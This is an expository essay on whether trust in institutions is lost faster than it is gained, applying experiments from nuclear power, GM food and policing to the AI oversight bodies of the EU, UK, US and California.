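# Asymmetric trust and the long-run legitimacy of AI oversight institutions

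## Trust, legitimacy and the bodies that oversee AI

Trust asymmetry is the claim that a negative event lowers trust in an institution more than a comparable positive event raises it. Most people know it from the saying that trust takes years to build and a moment to lose. Psychologists have tested versions of it since the early 1990s, at first in relation to nuclear power. Regulators and company directors often repeat it as settled fact.

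The claim that trust is easier to lose than to win matters for AI because several governments now run oversight bodies that set, test or enforce rules for AI developers. These bodies are young, their subject is technical, and much of their work happens out of public view. If the claim holds for them, one early blunder could lose them support that years of competent work would not win back. If it holds only under some conditions, a regulator who assumes it always holds may become needlessly secretive or timid.

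### Trust, trustworthiness and legitimacy

Trust is the willingness to rely on an institution whose conduct one cannot personally check. An airline passenger who has never seen a maintenance log trusts the aviation authority in this sense. An institution is trustworthy if it deserves that reliance, which depends on its competence, honesty and care for the public. Legitimacy is the belief that an institution has the right to decide and should be obeyed, even when one dislikes a decision.

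Trust, trustworthiness and legitimacy diverged in the case of Bernard Madoff, the American financier who ran a vast fraud until December 2008. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, had examined his business and reported no fraud. Its inspector general concluded in 2009 that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992 and had never taken the basic steps that would have exposed him. He also found that the agency's clean findings had reassured some hesitant investors. So for years people placed high trust in the SEC even though its trustworthiness, at least on this matter, was low. Trust fell after the scandal, but the SEC kept its right to regulate, and Congress gave it wider powers in 2010.

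Madoff's investors would have been better off trusting the SEC less. That is why some scholars reject the idea that a regulator should aim for as much trust as possible. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026), a study of attitudes to AI, cites Busuioc and Maggetti, who argue for calibrated trust, meaning trust based on accountability and demonstrated trustworthiness. By that standard, a fall in trust after a real failure is healthy. It is worrying when trust falls even though the institution did well, or stays high even though it did badly.

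### Three claims inside one saying

The saying that trust is "slow to build, quick to lose" combines three claims: that bad events affect trust more than good ones do, that people notice bad events more, and that lost trust is slow to return. Any of them could be true while the others are false, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

To show that bad events affect trust more than good ones, a researcher has to compare a bad event with a good one of the same size, and either measure trust before and after each or randomly assign people to hear about one or the other. Matching events for size is difficult. An accident and an accident-free year, for example, are not equivalent. A quiet year reveals little about a regulator because badly run regulators have quiet years too, whereas a serious cover-up is diagnostic because it is much more likely under a bad regulator than a good one. A person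 who reacts strongly to a cover-up and barely at all to a quiet year may therefore be reasoning well.

How much an event changes people's trust also depends on how much they trusted the institution beforehand. Suppose a citizen thinks it 90% likely that a regulator is sound, which is odds of nine to one. A bad event that is ten times as likely under an unsound regulator as under a sound one divides those odds by ten, and the citizen's confidence drops to 47%. A good event that is ten times as likely under a sound regulator multiplies the odds by ten, and confidence rises to 99%. The drop is 43 points and the rise is 9, even though the citizen gave both events the same weight.

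| Confidence beforehand | After the bad event | After the good event |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 47% | 99% |
| 50% | 9% | 91% |
| 10% | 1% | 53% |

The asymmetry reverses for the citizen who starts at 10%, because that person has little trust left to lose. Answers on a survey scale are not probabilities, so these figures are only illustrative. Still, a study that finds bigger falls than rises in trust does not by itself show that people overweight bad news. The bad event may have been more informative, or participants may have started near the top of the scale. Any serious test should therefore include prior trust, meaning how much a person trusted the institution before the event.

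The claim about noticing concerns which events people hear about at all. Testing it means counting the good and bad events that happened, then counting how many of each the press reported and how many the public can recall. An experiment that gives every participant a news story to read can't test this, because it removes the chance that they would have missed the story. An imbalance in what people notice is plausible in AI oversight. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. When testers find a flaw and the company fixes it, nobody is harmed and the press usually doesn't cover it. If this is the main source of asymmetry, a regulator can reduce it by publishing more of its successes. That will help much less if people overweight bad news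 even when they hear about the successes too.

Slow recovery is the hardest of the three to establish because it takes time to observe. Researchers need to ask the same questions, ideally of the same people, before the event, just after it, and again months or years later. They also need a record of what the institution did in between, because trust that stays low while an agency goes on misbehaving is not evidence of how slowly trust returns after reform. To show that trust returns *more* slowly than it grew, they need a measure of how fast it grew, which is available for few institutions.

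### The oversight bodies in late 2026

The European AI Office has the broadest powers to compel developers. It is part of the European Commission and enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the large models that can do many kinds of task. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the powers available to the office from 2 August 2026. The office can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model, with access to the source code if necessary, and require the developer to reduce a risk or, at the extreme, withdraw the model from the market. The Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 101 of the Act, the same ceiling applies to a developer that withholds information or refuses access to a model. Developers of the most powerful models must also report grave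 harms or malfunctions, which the Act calls "serious incidents". The staff is small for this mandate. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people. The office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, developers of the most advanced models must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which is better known for responding to wildfires and earthquakes. The deadline is 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Act gives the office no power to inspect models or fine companies. The state's attorney general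 enforces the Act and can seek up to $1 million per violation from the largest developers.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests new models for safety but has no comparable power to compel companies and depends on their voluntary cooperation. In June, Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) described a bill to write the centre into law, which had passed one committee vote. In July the centre's director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and Arvind Raman, head of its parent institute, became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. An Associated Press report in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) put its funding at $10 million a year, about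 an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The centre had also stopped publishing its research.

Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government founded in November 2023, has an advisory role. The institute describes its work on its website as research into what advanced AI can do and how to reduce the risks. It is well staffed by the standards of the field. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a ministerial statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) said it had more than 100 technical specialists. But it cannot force a company to hand over a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. On 19 October, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government tabled an amendment on AI incidents to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over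 foreign AI firms*, a critical piece, Smith (2026) reads the clause as giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies, require tests and impose sanctions. Those powers would go to the government, and not necessarily to the institute.

### Whose trust a regulator needs

A regulator depends on several groups, not only the public, and needs something different from each. It needs the public to take its warnings seriously and accept its reassurances. Companies have to believe that it will keep their secrets and treat their rivals at least as strictly, or they will give it only the information the law requires and argue over every request. Legislators supply its budget and powers. Foreign regulators decide whether to rely on its test results or repeat the work themselves. Christoph notes that the EU, the US, the UK, Japan and South Korea belong to a network that is developing shared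 evaluation methods, and that others can build on European findings only if those findings contain usable safety information.

A company's lawyers attend meetings with officials and can judge firsthand whether those officials are competent and fair, while members of the public see a headline at most. The same act can therefore raise trust in one group and lower it in the other.

The American centre is one example. Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Some observers thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics feared that officials might soften or bury its findings to please the industry. Both could be right, and the centre would then have more standing with its funders but less trust from people who cannot check its findings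 themselves.

In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the UK institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. Nothing in Cavanaugh and Camilleri's account suggests that the companies had lost faith in the institute's testers. The institute relied on the companies' goodwill, which turned out to depend partly on a foreign government. Legal powers would reduce that dependence but make relations with the companies somewhat less friendly. Smith warns that regulatory friction already delays British access to models, and cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the US, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK and 11% in the EU.

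The European office faces a similar tension whenever it settles a case. The AI Act lets the Commission accept binding commitments from a company and close the case without a fine. The company may see that as reasonable, while a campaigner may see it as too lenient. Leniency does not reliably win over companies either. Christoph argues that if early talks end in vague assurances, developers will conclude that the office is unwilling to confront them. They might like dealing with such a regulator but stop taking it seriously.

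### What surveys show, and what a new body starts with

The most direct figures come from a 2025 Pew Research Center survey that asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. The survey covered 28,333 adults outside the United States. Trust in one's own country ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece. In the United States, 44% trusted their country and 47% did not. In the median country, 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. In a 2025 study for the University of Melbourne and KPMG, Nicole Gillespie and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. They found that 70% thought AI needed regulation and 43% thought existing laws were adequate.

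Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 and found strong support for regulating AI in all seven. People who trusted their government were no more likely to support regulation than people who did not. Respondents also chose between pairs of invented regulatory proposals. Those in China, Germany, the UK and the US leaned towards government authority over self-regulation by companies, Brazilians leaned slightly towards self-regulation, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. These results don't measure confidence that a government would regulate well, but they suggest that an AI oversight body could lose a good deal of trust without the public concluding that nobody should oversee AI.

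Other researchers warn against inferring trust in a regulator from related attitudes. Flanders and Nungsari analysed World Values Survey answers from 40,960 people in 24 national samples, and treat trust in regulators, technology companies and scientific experts as not interchangeable. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. The word "trust" appeared on average more than 100 times per paper, but only about a tenth of the papers specifically studied trust.

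AI oversight bodies also start with little record of their own. The European office has had its full powers only since August 2026, and the British institute, the oldest of the group, is three years old. None has had time to build much stored support, the lasting goodwill that does not depend on an institution's latest decision. Until people have a record to judge, they probably base their opinion of these bodies on what they think of government in general, or of AI. Such opinions are likely to be weak, closer to the middle row of the table above than to the top. If so, the first revealing events could move trust a long way in either direction, and an early success could count for as much as an early failure.

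That is an inference, and few if any researchers have tested it directly by measuring trust in an AI oversight body before and after a particular event. The evidence on how trust responds to events comes from studies of power stations, police forces, vaccine regulators and courts, so applying it to AI means arguing by analogy.

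## The nuclear-plant news experiment of 1993

Paul Slovic, an American psychologist who studies how people judge risk, named trust asymmetry. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) argued that public disputes over hazards had become so bitter largely because people distrusted those who assess and manage risks, not because the public was ignorant or irrational. To show how easily that distrust arises, he reported an experiment he had run with three colleagues.

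In the experiment, 103 college students read 45 invented news items about a nuclear power plant. For each item, they decided whether it would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers, then rated the size of the effect from 1 (very small) to 7 (very powerful). Twenty-six items were good news and 19 were bad. Some came in opposite pairs, such as good and poor record keeping.

Slovic reported the share of students who rated each item 6 or 7. News that people living near the plant were less healthy than average got one of these ratings from 50.0% of students, while news that they were healthier than average got one from only 18.3%. The highest figure for any good item was 38.4%, for the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal authority to close the plant if they thought it unsafe.

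### Using all the ratings

Counting only the 6s and 7s discards most of the answers and can make a small difference look large. If ten students all rate one item 5 and another item 6, the share of high ratings is 0% for the first and 100% for the second, although they are only one point apart.

White and Eiser (2005), in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, therefore reanalyzed Slovic's data using every rating, on a scale from −7 to +7. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, give averages of −4.73 for bad items and +3.07 for good ones. The gap was too consistent across students to be chance, so Slovic's basic finding survives. But it looks less dramatic, because bad news had about one and a half times the effect of good news, whereas nearly three times as many students had given a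 high rating to the bad health news as to the good health news.

The averages have a weakness too, because they depend on which news items the researchers happened to write. One of the good items was the plant giving money to local charities, which hardly anyone would expect to affect trust much. Leaving it out would have raised the average for good news. The statistical test compares students, so it gives reason to expect similar answers from another group like them, but it doesn't guarantee that a different list of items would produce the same gap.

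The ranking of the items by average rating is more informative than the overall gap.

| | Largest effect on trust | Smallest effect on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Good news | Local board can close the plant; managers respond to any sign of problems; local advisory board set up; employees carefully trained | Plant gives to local charities; plant operates according to regulations; no evidence of withholding information; no problems in the past year |
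| Bad news | Records falsified; employees drunk on the job; no adequate emergency plan; plant covered up a problem | Plant gives nothing to local charities; serious accident brought under control; officials live far away; little communication with the community |

The news items that reduced trust the most were mostly about dishonesty and misconduct. A serious accident that the plant brought under control reduced trust much less than falsified records did, even though most people would rather live near a plant with bad paperwork than one with serious accidents. The good items that raised trust the most gave outsiders some power over the plant or showed managers looking for problems, while a year without problems ranked 23rd of the 26 good items.

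White and Eiser also sorted the items into general policies, such as careful training, and single events, such as an accident. For events, the average effect was 5.10 for bad news and 2.50 for good news, a gap of 2.60 points. For policies, it was 4.35 for bad news and 3.64 for good news, a gap of 0.71. So most of the asymmetry in Slovic's data comes from single events. Slovic had not designed the study for this comparison, which is one reason White and Eiser ran a new experiment.

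### Slovic's four reasons

Slovic gave four reasons why trust should be easier to destroy than to create:

1. Bad events are easier to notice. An accident or a lie is a specific incident, while good performance is often too indistinct to count as an event at all. Slovic asked how many positive events there are in one day of a plant running safely.
2. Bad events carry more weight when people do hear about them.
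3. People find sources of bad news more credible than sources of good news. Slovic's example was animal testing. People had little confidence that animal tests predict effects on humans, but when a test found that a chemical caused cancer in animals, they became much readier to believe it.
4. Distrust feeds itself. People avoid an institution that they distrust, so they miss experiences that might change their minds. They also interpret whatever it does next in the light of what they already think.

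The experiment tested only the claim about weight, since every student read every item and answered only once. It did not compare more and less credible sources. It also did not measure how long trust takes to rebuild, though some people cite it as proof that this takes years.

The claim that distrust feeds itself also creates a problem for the saying. If people interpret news in the light of what they already think, then people who trust an institution should tend to explain away bad news about it, and their trust should be fairly hard to destroy. Eiser and White make this argument and cite a follow-up using Slovic's items, *New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002), in which good news did more for people who already trusted the nuclear industry, while people with little trust found bad news more informative.

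### Why a bigger fall can be reasonable

An unbiased person would often give bad news extra weight, because an accident is stronger evidence of how a plant is run than a quiet year is. The table in the previous section left out this difference, and Slovic presented the extra weight as a psychological tendency. Suppose a badly run plant has a 20% chance of an accident in any year, and a well-run plant has a 1% chance. A resident thinks the local plant is equally likely to be well run or badly run, which is odds of one to one.

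The resident updates by Bayes' rule, as in the earlier table. An accident multiplies the odds that the plant is well run by 1/20 (1% divided by 20%), and a quiet year multiplies them by 99/80, or about 1.24.

| What happens in the year | Chance at a well-run plant | Chance at a badly run plant | Confidence that the plant is well run (from 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 1% | 20% | 5% |
| No accident | 99% | 80% | 55% |

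Confidence falls by 45 points after an accident and rises by 5 after a quiet year. It would take about 14 quiet years to bring it back to 50%. So even an unbiased resident would lose trust quickly and regain it slowly.

The effect is stronger when accidents are rarer. If the yearly chance of an accident were 2% at the badly run plant and 0.1% at the well-run one, an accident would be just as damning, because it would still be 20 times as likely at the badly run plant. But a quiet year would be almost equally likely at both, so recovering from one accident would take about 156 quiet years. This matters for AI oversight bodies because part of their job is to prevent disasters that would be rare even under a poor regulator. A clean record on such disasters is very weak evidence that a body is any good, so the public would be right not to be impressed by it.

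The same reasoning fits many of Slovic's items. The two health items are matched only in their wording. A leaking plant could make its neighbours ill, but even the best-run plant can't do much to make them healthier than average. News of poor health nearby is therefore evidence about the managers, while news of good health is mostly evidence about something else, such as local incomes. Everyone expects a nuclear plant to follow regulations, so learning that it does adds little. Charitable giving has almost nothing to do with safety, and both versions of that item came last in their lists.

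The citizens' board is the opposite case, because managers who know that their plant is unsafe have a strong reason to refuse one. Accepting a board is therefore good evidence that a plant's managers have little to hide. But some students may have been rating the extra protection instead, since a board with power to close the plant would make it safer whatever the managers were like. In that case, the board would have reduced the students' need for trust, because somebody else could check on the managers.

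Evidence from outside nuclear power suggests that people weigh behaviour roughly this way. In a 1986 study, the psychologists Myron Rothbart and Bernadette Park asked people how many instances of behaviour it would take to confirm or disconfirm that someone had a trait. The study covered 150 personality traits, with 10 or 11 people making each kind of judgment. Favourable traits took more instances to confirm and fewer to disconfirm than unfavourable ones. Slovic cited this work in support of his own.

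Moore, Behrends and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of the Baserate Frequency of Correspondent Behavior and Trait Stereotypes*, looked for the cause of the asymmetry by asking people how common the behaviours were. Rare behaviour counts for much more than common behaviour, which is expected of everyone. Sanbonmatsu, Adams and White (2022), in *Perceived changes in trait attributions to others and the self*, explain the asymmetry using honesty as an example. Even dishonest people tell the truth much of the time, so one honest act hardly shows that someone is honest. Honest people are expected to always be honest, so a few lies are enough to change one's mind about them.

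If the asymmetry depends on rarity, it should shrink or reverse wherever good behaviour is rarer than bad. Mende-Siedlecki, Baron and Todorov (2013) found this in *Diagnostic value underlies asymmetric updating of impressions*. Bad acts weighed more when people judged someone's morality, but good performances weighed more when they judged ability, because high ability is rare. Tausch, Kenworthy and Hewstone (2007) repeated the trait study in *The confirmability and disconfirmability of trait concepts revisited* and found a strong negative bias for warmth traits, but a weaker one or none for competence. If these findings about individuals carry over to institutions, a lie would reduce trust in a regulator more than an honest technical mistake would, and an impressive technical success could raise trust more than a mistake of similar size would lower it.

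None of this shows that the students in Slovic's study reacted by the right amount. Their average ratings of −4.73 and +3.07 could reflect an overreaction to bad news, a sensible response or even an underreaction. To find out which, one would have to ask them how likely each event was under good and bad management, then compare their ratings with what Bayes' rule implies.

### Weak points in the design

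The most serious problem is that the students predicted their own change in trust, and nobody measured it before and after they read an item. *Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2021) compared this kind of question with randomised experiments, in which some people saw a piece of information and others did not. One test concerned Tony Cornish, a Republican legislator in Minnesota whom a colleague had accused of sexual harassment. When asked directly, 87% of Democrats said the accusation made them less likely to support him, while most Republicans said it made no difference. In the experiment, the accusation had almost no effect on Democrats but lowered Republicans' support for him by two points on a seven-point scale.

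Graham and Coppock think people often answer such a question with their overall opinion, and that the Democrats were mostly saying they didn't like Cornish. The self-reports pointed in the opposite direction to the experiment in 12 of 20 cases (ten pieces of information for each of two parties), though some of the measured effects were close to zero. Slovic's students may have done something similar. A student who disliked nuclear power could have rated bad news high and good news low to express that dislike, and the result would look like trust asymmetry even if no item would have changed that student's mind.

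The events were also hypothetical, and real ones may have a smaller effect. Eiser and two colleagues happened to send out a survey on nuclear power shortly before the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, and they contacted the same people afterwards. Opposition had grown, both to a plant about 16 km away and to building new ones. But the shift was modest, and people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones well. This is only a partial check, because the survey measured attitudes to nuclear power rather than trust in a plant's managers, and Chernobyl was a foreign plant.

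A laboratory study, *Vulnerability or resilience?* (Zhu, Yao and Jiang, 2023), points the other way. In it, 286 Chinese students played a game in which they could take a safe sum or rely on a partner to share a larger one fairly. Among students who learned from playing, a bad outcome lowered their willingness to rely on the partner by 1.32 points on a nine-point scale, and a good one raised it by 0.40. Students who relied only on descriptions reacted about equally to good and bad information, so invented news items may understate the asymmetry. However, the difference between the drop and the rise in the first group was only just significant, and playing for a few yuan is very different from judging a nuclear plant.

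Slovic's participants were also all college students, most of them presumably at school when Chernobyl exploded. They may not resemble older people, or people who live beside a plant and know someone who works there. Each participant rated all 45 items, so reading about falsified records and drunken employees could have made good record keeping seem dull by comparison. Someone who read a single newspaper story would not make that comparison.

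The study covered only one industry, which many people already feared. If the students began with little trust in nuclear managers, equally informative good and bad news should have produced larger rises in trust than falls. They reported larger falls, which suggests that the bad news was better evidence, that the students were generally biased towards bad news, or that they were expressing an existing dislike of nuclear power. An experiment on a less feared industry can help separate the last two explanations. When White and Eiser ran one on pharmaceuticals, the asymmetry was smaller.

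## Later experiments: other industries, policies and admitted errors

Drug companies made a useful comparison because people viewed them more favourably than nuclear power companies. White and Eiser wrote twelve news items, six good and six bad, and told participants that the items came from one industry or the other. In a conference paper summarising the results, Eiser and White report that the asymmetry held for nuclear power but reversed for pharmaceuticals, where good news raised trust more than bad news lowered it.

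The journal article makes a more limited claim. The asymmetry was weaker for drug companies, and good policies affected trust more than bad ones did. But a single bad event still reduced trust in drug companies more than a single good event increased it.

Since similar news had different effects in the two industries, a fixed tendency to overweight bad news can't be the whole explanation. But drug companies had a better reputation than the nuclear industry, and a lapse at a nuclear plant can also do far more harm, so people may have reacted to the stakes rather than the reputation. The sample was also small, as the statistics for the nuclear items imply that about 36 people rated them.

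### What people already believe

Reputation could matter because people interpret news through what they already think. *New Information and Social Trust* examined this in two surveys, on the nuclear industry and the food supply. People who distrusted an industry trusted it less than other people did after both good and bad news, but that alone proves little because they trusted it less to begin with. The better evidence is that distrustful people rated bad news about nuclear power as more informative than good news.

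If distrustful people give good news less weight, a distrusted institution will gain much less from one good event than in the opening section's worked example, where a citizen who starts at 10% gains 43 points.

People who distrust managers may have good reason to discount good news more than bad news. Someone who thinks the managers lie should discount their announcement that they train staff carefully. The same person has no reason to discount bad news when it comes, as it often does, from an inspector, a journalist, or managers who have nothing to gain by admitting it.

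The pattern also appeared for food additives. Eiser and White describe a 2001 experiment in which Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich found that people trusted a message more when it described a food colouring as harmful than when it described it as safe. Mathew White and three colleagues repeated the comparison in 2003. Bad news about colourings had the larger effect only among people who already disliked them. For vitamins, which most people like, good news tended to have the larger effect.

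*Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) used a survey about genetically modified (GM) food to try to separate a bias towards bad news from a bias towards one's existing beliefs. Among the 396 people surveyed in Britain, bad events affected trust more than good ones. Either bias could have produced that average, because most of the British public opposed GM food. The two biases would, however, produce different results once respondents were divided by their attitude to GM food.

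| Attitude to GM food | Prediction if people overweight bad news | Prediction if people favour news that fits their beliefs | What the survey found |
|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | Bad news counts more | Good news counts more | People interpreted events to fit their support |
| Undecided | Bad news counts more | Neither counts more | Bad news counted more |
| Against | Bad news counts more | Bad news counts more | People interpreted events to fit their opposition |

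Existing beliefs explained most of the pattern, but the undecided respondents still gave bad news more weight. They may have been biased, or the bad events may have been better evidence, as some of the bad items in Slovic's list were.

The undecided group matters most for AI oversight, because few people can have a firm opinion of a body such as the European AI Office. Poortinga and Pidgeon's result is a reason to expect an early failure to affect this group's trust more than an early success would, although the opening section suggested that the two might have equal effects when opinions are weak.

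Most of these studies asked about the companies responsible for a hazard, whereas AI oversight concerns regulators. A person who fears AI may distrust AI companies and for that reason welcome a body that polices them, so news of a dangerous model could lower trust in its developer and raise trust in the regulator that caught it. Poortinga and Pidgeon did ask about regulation, and found four measures especially important for maintaining trust in it: labelling GM products, consulting the public, making biotechnology companies liable for damage, and making a test available to detect GM produce. Labels and tests let people check for themselves, so, like the citizens' board in Slovic's list, they reduce how much people have to take on trust.

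Some researchers think the whole argument mixes two kinds of trust. *The Mechanism of Trust in Risk perception*, a 2013 review, sets out the view of Timothy Earle, Cvetkovich and Siegrist, who separate trust based on shared values from confidence based on performance. On their account, shared-value trust is resilient and responds evenly to good and bad news, while confidence breaks when an institution falls short of a standard. The review criticizes Slovic for mixing the two and for picking a hazard that many people would not accept at all. The account fits the people who explained away news about GM food, but it fits Slovic's ranking less well, since falsified records, which look like a breach of values, did far more damage than a serious accident that the plant controlled.

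### Lasting policies and single events

Eiser and White expected policies, good or bad, to affect trust more than single events, because a policy governs many future cases and so reveals more about the institution. Slovic's items supported this only for good news, while Eiser and White's own experiment on nuclear managers gave a clearer result. The two studies used different rating scales, so the ratio of bad to good is easier to compare than the averages.

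| Study | Kind of news | Average effect of bad news | Average effect of good news | Bad divided by good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovic's 1993 items (scale to 7) | Single events | 5.10 | 2.50 | 2.0 |
| | Policies | 4.35 | 3.64 | 1.2 |
| White and Eiser's items (scale to 3) | Single events | 1.55 | 0.83 | 1.9 |
| | Policies | 1.68 | 1.69 | 1.0 |

In both studies a bad event had about twice the effect of a good one. For policies the gap was small in Slovic's data and absent in the new experiment, even though the industry was nuclear power. Eiser and White explain this using Slovic's point that good events are harder to notice than bad ones. But good and bad policies are about equally definite, so they have similar effects.

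They advise organisations that want to build trust to describe the policies that constrain their conduct and spend less effort publicising single good deeds. Participants in these experiments, however, took each policy as fact, whereas a real announcement is only a promise that distrustful people may not believe. A regulator that announces a strict policy and then breaks it also gives the public a bad event that is easy to describe.

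### Misses, false alarms and openness

Eiser and White took their next idea from the study of perception. In a typical experiment, a person sits in a dark room and says whether a faint light has come on. The answer can be a hit (reporting a light that was there), a miss (overlooking it), a false alarm (reporting a light that was not there) or an all-clear (correctly reporting no light). Anyone who manages a hazard faces the same four possibilities when judging whether there is danger.

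In such answers, psychologists distinguish between how well a person can tell light from darkness and how readily the person says "yes" when unsure. Someone with terrible eyesight can avoid every miss by always saying "yes". Eiser and White proposed that the public judges hazard managers on their skill, their caution and whether they tell people what happened.

They tested the idea on nuclear power, travel vaccinations, computer viruses and the licensing of new drugs. In the nuclear experiment, 64 participants (a number inferred from the statistics) rated how eight events would change their trust in a plant's managers. Each of the four outcomes appeared twice, once with open handling and once with closed. In the open false alarm, managers shut down the plant and warned residents because of a warning system that turned out to be faulty. In the closed one, they evacuated staff over a suspected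 fire without telling residents. In the open miss, managers publicly admitted that they had been wrong to ignore corrosion in a storage tank, which had led to a toxic release.

Open handling raised trust by 0.22 points on average, and closed handling lowered it by 0.80. Cautious decisions (hits and false alarms) raised it by 0.37. The paper prints an average of −1.96 for misses and all-clears, which can't be right. The mean of all eight events is −0.29, whether calculated from the open and closed averages or from those for correct and incorrect decisions. If cautious decisions averaged +0.37, the others must have averaged about −0.95, so the printed figure is probably a misprint for −0.96.

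Whether managers had judged the danger correctly made little difference to trust. Correct decisions averaged −0.19 and incorrect ones −0.39, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was small mainly because an open false alarm raised trust even more than an open hit did. A closed false alarm barely changed trust. Only the closed miss lowered trust heavily, and the open miss lowered it much less, despite the toxic release. White and Eiser (2006), in *Marginal Trust in Risk Managers*, reported two experiments with the same eight types of event and named this pattern the "False Alarm Effect".

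One likely reason a false alarm earns more trust than a correct warning is that managers who care mostly about output would not stop a plant on a doubtful signal, so stopping it is evidence that they put safety first. A correct warning gives the same evidence, but it also reveals that something at the plant had gone wrong.

Participants may also have been adding up separate judgments about skill, caution and openness. The averages above allow a rough check. If each quality added or subtracted a fixed amount regardless of the other two, the eight events would have the following averages.

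| Outcome | Open handling (calculated) | Closed handling (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | +0.98 | −0.04 |
| False alarm | +0.78 | −0.24 |
| All-clear | −0.34 | −1.36 |
| Miss | −0.54 | −1.56 |

These calculated scores, unlike the measured ones, show that a closed miss would come last even if people had no special hatred of cover-ups, because it combines a wrong judgment, a lack of caution and silence. Simple addition alone does not explain why an open false alarm scored higher than an open hit, or why a closed miss scored so far below a closed all-clear.

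Those extra effects have not held up well. *The Intuitive Detection Theorist (IDT) Model of Trust in Hazard Managers* (White and Johnson, 2010) combined three experiments and four surveys by two research teams, the closest thing to a meta-analysis of this work. Skill, caution and openness all mattered for trust, largely regardless of the hazard, the method or the team. Interactions among them, such as openness mattering more after one kind of outcome than another, were weak and contradictory. So there is good evidence that openness and caution raise trust, but weaker evidence that a false alarm raises it more than a success does.

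White and Johnson also found that the three qualities together explained an average of 43% of the variation in trust. That figure probably overstates how much an agency could gain by changing its conduct, because four of the seven studies were surveys, in which people who already like an agency may well rate it as skilled, careful and honest.

The eight-event design also leaves out successful cover-ups. Participants read about every closed event, so in effect every concealment came to light. Suppose admitting a miss lowers trust by one unit, while concealing it lowers trust by three units if people find out and by nothing if they don't. Concealment then reduces trust more on average only if the chance of discovery is above one in three. Below that, an institution that cared only about its reputation would conceal its misses and keep trust it did not deserve.

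Managers in the open miss admitted that they had been wrong, so the effect of disclosing a failure can't be separated from the effect of accepting blame for it. The open false alarm didn't mention any harm to residents, whereas real safety pauses, including those in vaccination campaigns, can leave people without something they need.

### Better measurements of the same effects

Participants in most of these experiments predicted how their own trust would change, the weakness that Graham and Coppock exposed. *Is Bad Always Stronger Than Good?* (Liang, 2026) avoided it by measuring trust after people read a news story. Liang randomly assigned 1,973 people in China to read about a fried-dough seller who changed his cooking oil every day, to read about a restaurant manager who broke food safety rules by reusing old oil, or to read no story. Everyone then said how far most people in society can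 be trusted. Compared with no story, the bad story lowered trust by 0.43 standard deviations and the good one raised it by 0.23.

That ratio, 1.9, is close to the ratios for single events in the table above. The participants were mostly young and well educated, and the question was about people in general, so the experiment does not show that an agency would lose trust in the same proportion. But it makes it harder to dismiss the asymmetry as a result of asking people to guess their own reactions.

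Conchie and Burns (2008), in *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations*, surveyed 393 student nurses about how an employer communicated the risks of their work. Silence lowered their trust in the employer's risk management more than open communication raised it. This may be because people expect to be told about risks, so openness only meets their expectations.

Larger studies do not always confirm older findings in this field. Schneider and van Harreveld, in *Is the effect of trust on risk perceptions a matter of knowledge*, repeated a well-known study by Siegrist and Cvetkovich with 1,070 participants and 33 risks. The original had found that trust in authorities was related to people's views of a risk only when they felt they knew little about it, and the new results contradicted this. The replication does not bear directly on false alarms or cover-ups, but the eight-event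 nuclear experiment had far fewer participants, and no one seems to have repeated it on that scale.

### Who pays for a false alarm

Eiser and White expected the public to be less forgiving of police who shoot an innocent person than of a nuclear plant that shuts down unnecessarily, because the shooting harms the victim, while the company bears much of the cost of the shutdown. White, Cohrs and Göritz (2007), in *The police officer's terrorist dilemma*, gave 1,153 people scenarios in which an officer had to decide whether to shoot a suspected terrorist. They varied whether the suspect was armed, whether the officer fired and how bad the consequences were.

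People trusted officers more when the officers judged correctly, and also when they fired. The preference for firing depended on the consequences, so people were not simply rewarding decisive action. It also depended on people's scores for right-wing authoritarianism, which the researchers used to measure preference for a tough stance on terrorism. Among high scorers, trust was positive even when the police shot an unarmed suspect. Low scorers lost no trust in the police after a failure to stop a minor attack that killed civilians.

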